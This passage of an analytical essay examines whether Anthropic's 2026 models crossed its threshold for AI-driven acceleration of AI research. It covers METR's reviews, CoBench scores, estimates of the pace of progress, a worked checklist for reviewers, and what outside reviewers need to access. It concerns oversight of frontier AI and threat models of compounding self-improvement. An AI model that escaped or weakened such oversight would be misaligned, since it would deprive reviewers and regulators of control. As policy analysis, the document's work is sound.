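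The April survey shows how little information such small groups provide. In February, 5 of 16 people at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". In April, the comparable number was four or five of 18, although Mythos Preview was a much stronger model.

In May, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond its best existing model. Comparing a new model with an older one is a sensible shortcut, but it is only as reliable as the judgment about whether the older model crossed the threshold. It also works better for a threshold on what a model can do than for one on the pace of research. A model that is no more capable but much cheaper to run could still speed up research, because staff could run many more copies.

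Anthropic judged that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, remained well below the level of its human engineers. For Fable 5.1, released after the August risk report, Anthropic again found the risk low. It wrote that the model was well below the level of its researchers and engineers, that the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends", and that METR's testing was consistent with this.

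A new model that fits the trend is reassuring only if the trend itself is reassuring. If the capability index had started rising twice as fast as before, new models could still fit the steeper trend. By autumn, Anthropic itself estimated that the trend had become at least 1.5 times as steep.

### The August 2026 report

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to July 15, a week after the company's latest rewording of its threshold took effect. In it, Anthropic raised its risk rating for automated research from very low to low. According to 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), Anthropic was also less confident than before because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements and it was seeing early signs of acceleration. It still judged that AI had not doubled the pace of its research.

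The report also revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described as more capable than Mythos 5. Staff were using both models heavily for coding, AI agent work and generating data. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic intended to keep Model 2 for internal use. Model 2 therefore lacked the months of public use that METR had relied on to uphold the February verdict.

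Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, for whether a model could replace its staff. The model has to find the root cause of problems that came up in the company's own work and that staff went on to solve. To keep the test hard, Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably.

| Model | Capability index (AECI) | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 54.8% |
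| Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.79 | 62.8% |
| Mark for replacing research staff | none | 85% |

Mowshowitz says Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace Anthropic's research staff. 新智元 says 85% is the success rate of Anthropic's researchers. Both could be right if Anthropic set the threshold at its researchers' success rate.

Mythos 5 scores higher than Mythos Preview on the index but lower on CoBench. This is especially surprising because Anthropic removed problems that Mythos Preview solved easily, which should have lowered Mythos Preview's score relative to the other models. Either CoBench is noisy or it tests a skill that the index mostly misses. If noise caused the 4.5-point drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, Model 2's 8-point lead is not much larger than a difference produced by noise.

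CoBench also leaves out much of a researcher's job, because each problem has a known answer and someone had already noticed it and thought it worth solving. A model could reach 85% and still be bad at choosing what to work on. A model at 62.8% might already speed up research a great deal, because people can supply the judgement it lacks. The gap between 62.8% and 85% is therefore decent evidence that Model 2 could not replace the research staff, but almost no evidence about whether the pace of research had doubled.

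In response to one gap METR had pointed out, Anthropic looked at automated research in other fields. One person it interviewed about robotics thought AI was speeding up research in that field by about 10%. In biotechnology, AI had so far had little effect on development time because of physical bottlenecks. A single interviewee is weak evidence, but this fits the assumption that acceleration would show up in AI research first.

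### A warning of what?

Anthropic explained in August that the most acute case it worries about is automated research compounding until effective compute grows by a factor of between 10³ and 10¹⁰ within a year. It regards a doubling of the pace as "a potential early warning, rather than evidence that the threat has already materialized".

How early the warning comes depends on whether the danger begins at the lower or upper end of that range. In Anthropic's example of ninefold growth a year, a factor of 10³ is about 3.1 years of normal progress and a factor of 10¹⁰ is about 10.5 years. If normal growth is 24-fold a year, as in the estimates at the start, they are about 2.2 and 7.2 years. A doubling would come well before the upper end on either baseline, but only just before the lower end on the faster one. In 2024 Anthropic had set its threshold at roughly a thousandfold growth in a year,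 which is now the lower end of the range for the most acute danger.

### Had Anthropic already crossed it?

METR also reviewed the August verdict, this time with far more data, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true if the threshold is an early warning, because a company can then cross it while the danger is still some way off. The claim that risk is low and the claim that the threshold has not been crossed therefore need separate arguments.

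Cotra went further and concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the company had crossed the threshold by the autumn. Whether that is right depends partly on the baseline. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Suppose AI had already contributed a tenth of the earlier pace:

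- The earlier pace without AI was 0.9. The present pace is 1.9 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.1 times as fast, so progress has doubled compared with the past.
- The present pace without AI would be 0.9 + 0.18 = 1.08, because other causes account for a fifth of the increase of 0.9. The present pace is 1.9 ÷ 1.08, or about 1.76 times as fast, so progress has not doubled compared with what it would be today without AI.

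Cotra summarises Anthropic's rule as requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. This is the first comparison, so on these central figures Anthropic had narrowly crossed the threshold. It would fall short on a stricter reading that also required progress to be twice as fast as it would be today without AI. METR's interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so on either reading the threshold may or may not have been crossed. The rule also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing, so Cotra's verdict would be reasonable as a forecast even if the observed figures fell short.

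Cotra also checked whether a doubling in the pace of overall progress fits what staff report. Cotra estimates that a doubling would require software to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researchers would then have to work about 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that by now they would have to work about 10 times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. This match is weaker evidence of a doubling than it looks, because staff have tended to overestimate their gains and the calculation allows a wide range. A true gain of 6, for example, would fit the range of 4 to 9 but would be too small to sustain a doubling if Cotra's later estimate of 10 is right.

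OpenAI applied a different kind of threshold in November, when it placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its High level for self-improvement. That level concerns how much a model helps researchers. OpenAI can investigate this by testing the model and seeing how staff use it, and doesn't have to estimate how fast the company would progress without AI. So although OpenAI concluded that its threshold had been crossed and Anthropic concluded that its own had not yet been, OpenAI's research had not necessarily accelerated more.

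News coverage tends to leave out what caused a speedup. AP (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That describes the pace fairly, but a company could also double its pace by buying enough chips.

### Questions for a reviewer

Suppose a company has set its threshold at an overall progress multiplier of 2, and also counts a doubling that it expects before its next report, in six months. Its staff report that AI makes their work four times as valuable. A controlled trial found developers only 1.25 times as fast. The company's capability index is rising 1.8 times as fast as it used to. Someone who wants to raise the alarm can cite the survey, and someone who wants to avoid it can cite the trial. The numbers here are invented, but a reviewer could work through any such case in this order:

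1. What exactly does the threshold require? The reviewer should settle this before looking at the results, or it becomes tempting to pick the meaning that gives a convenient answer. Here it is the pace with AI divided by the pace without it. None of the three figures is that number.

2. Which people and models does each piece of evidence cover, and from when? The trial finished six months ago, with an older model, and developers held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The survey covers the newest internal model. The slope reflects work that staff did with several models over the past year.

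3. In which direction is each figure probably wrong? The reviewer compares a random sample of survey answers with the work itself and lowers the gain from 4 to 2.5. Allowing for the newer model and the missing tasks raises the trial's figure from 1.25 to 1.6. Labour acceleration is then probably somewhere between 1.6 and 2.5.

4. What does this mean for overall progress? With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, and algorithms supplying two thirds of progress, the multiplier is between 1.20 and 1.44. Trying exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 widens this to between 1.10 and 1.60.

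5. How much of the trend has other causes? Company records show that research staff and experiment compute are both 30% above where past growth would have put them. Algorithmic research could go up to 1.3 times as fast for that reason alone, and overall progress 1.2 times as fast. Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 gives a multiplier of 1.5.

6. Do the figures now agree? They started at 4, 1.25 and 1.8, and now they all point to somewhere between 1.2 and 1.5. If they were still far apart, the reviewer should look for the reason rather than take an average, since an average of two different quantities means nothing.

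7. Where will the multiplier be by the next verdict? Suppose the reviewer settles on 1.45, and the same method gave 1.2 six months ago. Another rise in the same proportion gives about 1.75 in six months, and one more gives about 2.1 in a year. The company hasn't crossed the threshold and shouldn't expect to before its next report, but it should expect to before the one after that. If its safeguards take longer than a year to prepare, it is already late.

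8. Which single judgement could reverse the verdict? Here it is the correction to the survey. If the gain really were 4 and the exponent 0.7, the multiplier would be about 2.09 and the company would be over its threshold today. The reviewer should say so and describe the sample of work behind the correction, so that a second reviewer can check it.

The verdict should include the estimate, the range and the forecast. "Below 2" would be true in this case, but it would leave out that the company has about a year left. Anthropic's public wording in August had the same fault.

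### Who should decide

The company has to make the first decision, because it has the data and some decisions can't wait for an outsider. Anthropic now reviews a model before staff use it widely, and it first gave Model 2 a limited internal trial. Mowshowitz points out that this review is much shorter than the one before a public release and relies mostly on tests of earlier versions of the model.

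But a company that decides it has crossed its own threshold takes on costs and makes regulation more likely, so it should not be the only judge. Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so. The report includes Claude's review of the section on misalignment. That review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but a model can hardly be an independent judge of its own safety.

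METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show how much the terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, set out the terms for a different part of the August report:

| METR's review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | The report, a private supplement and written answers | Could redact or veto; did neither |
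| Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Automated research, August report, with the wider assessment | Private report, internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR learned far more in the last case, but the public could check less of its reasoning. This is probably unavoidable when the best evidence is also useful to competitors, so one outside reviewer is not enough. A government body should be able to read the full version and question both the company and the reviewer. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

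For a verdict on pace, an outside reviewer needs at least:

- the scores of all models, including unreleased ones, and the dates when staff began to use them
- yearly figures for research staff, training compute and experiment compute
- every survey response with the exact wording, including answers that people later changed
- records of who ran which experiments, and a free choice of whom to interview
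- use of the newest internal model
- the right to publish a conclusion without the company's approval, and to say what the company removed and whether the conclusion depends on it.

METR had much of this in the autumn. Mowshowitz lists data on each stage of training, on compute and on the scores of internal models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and that METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

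Reviewers also need access to more than one company. Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead or if its competitors can show that they are being careful, and reviewers can't judge either condition by looking at Anthropic alone. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study in which it tested the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so companies will sometimes agree to give such access.
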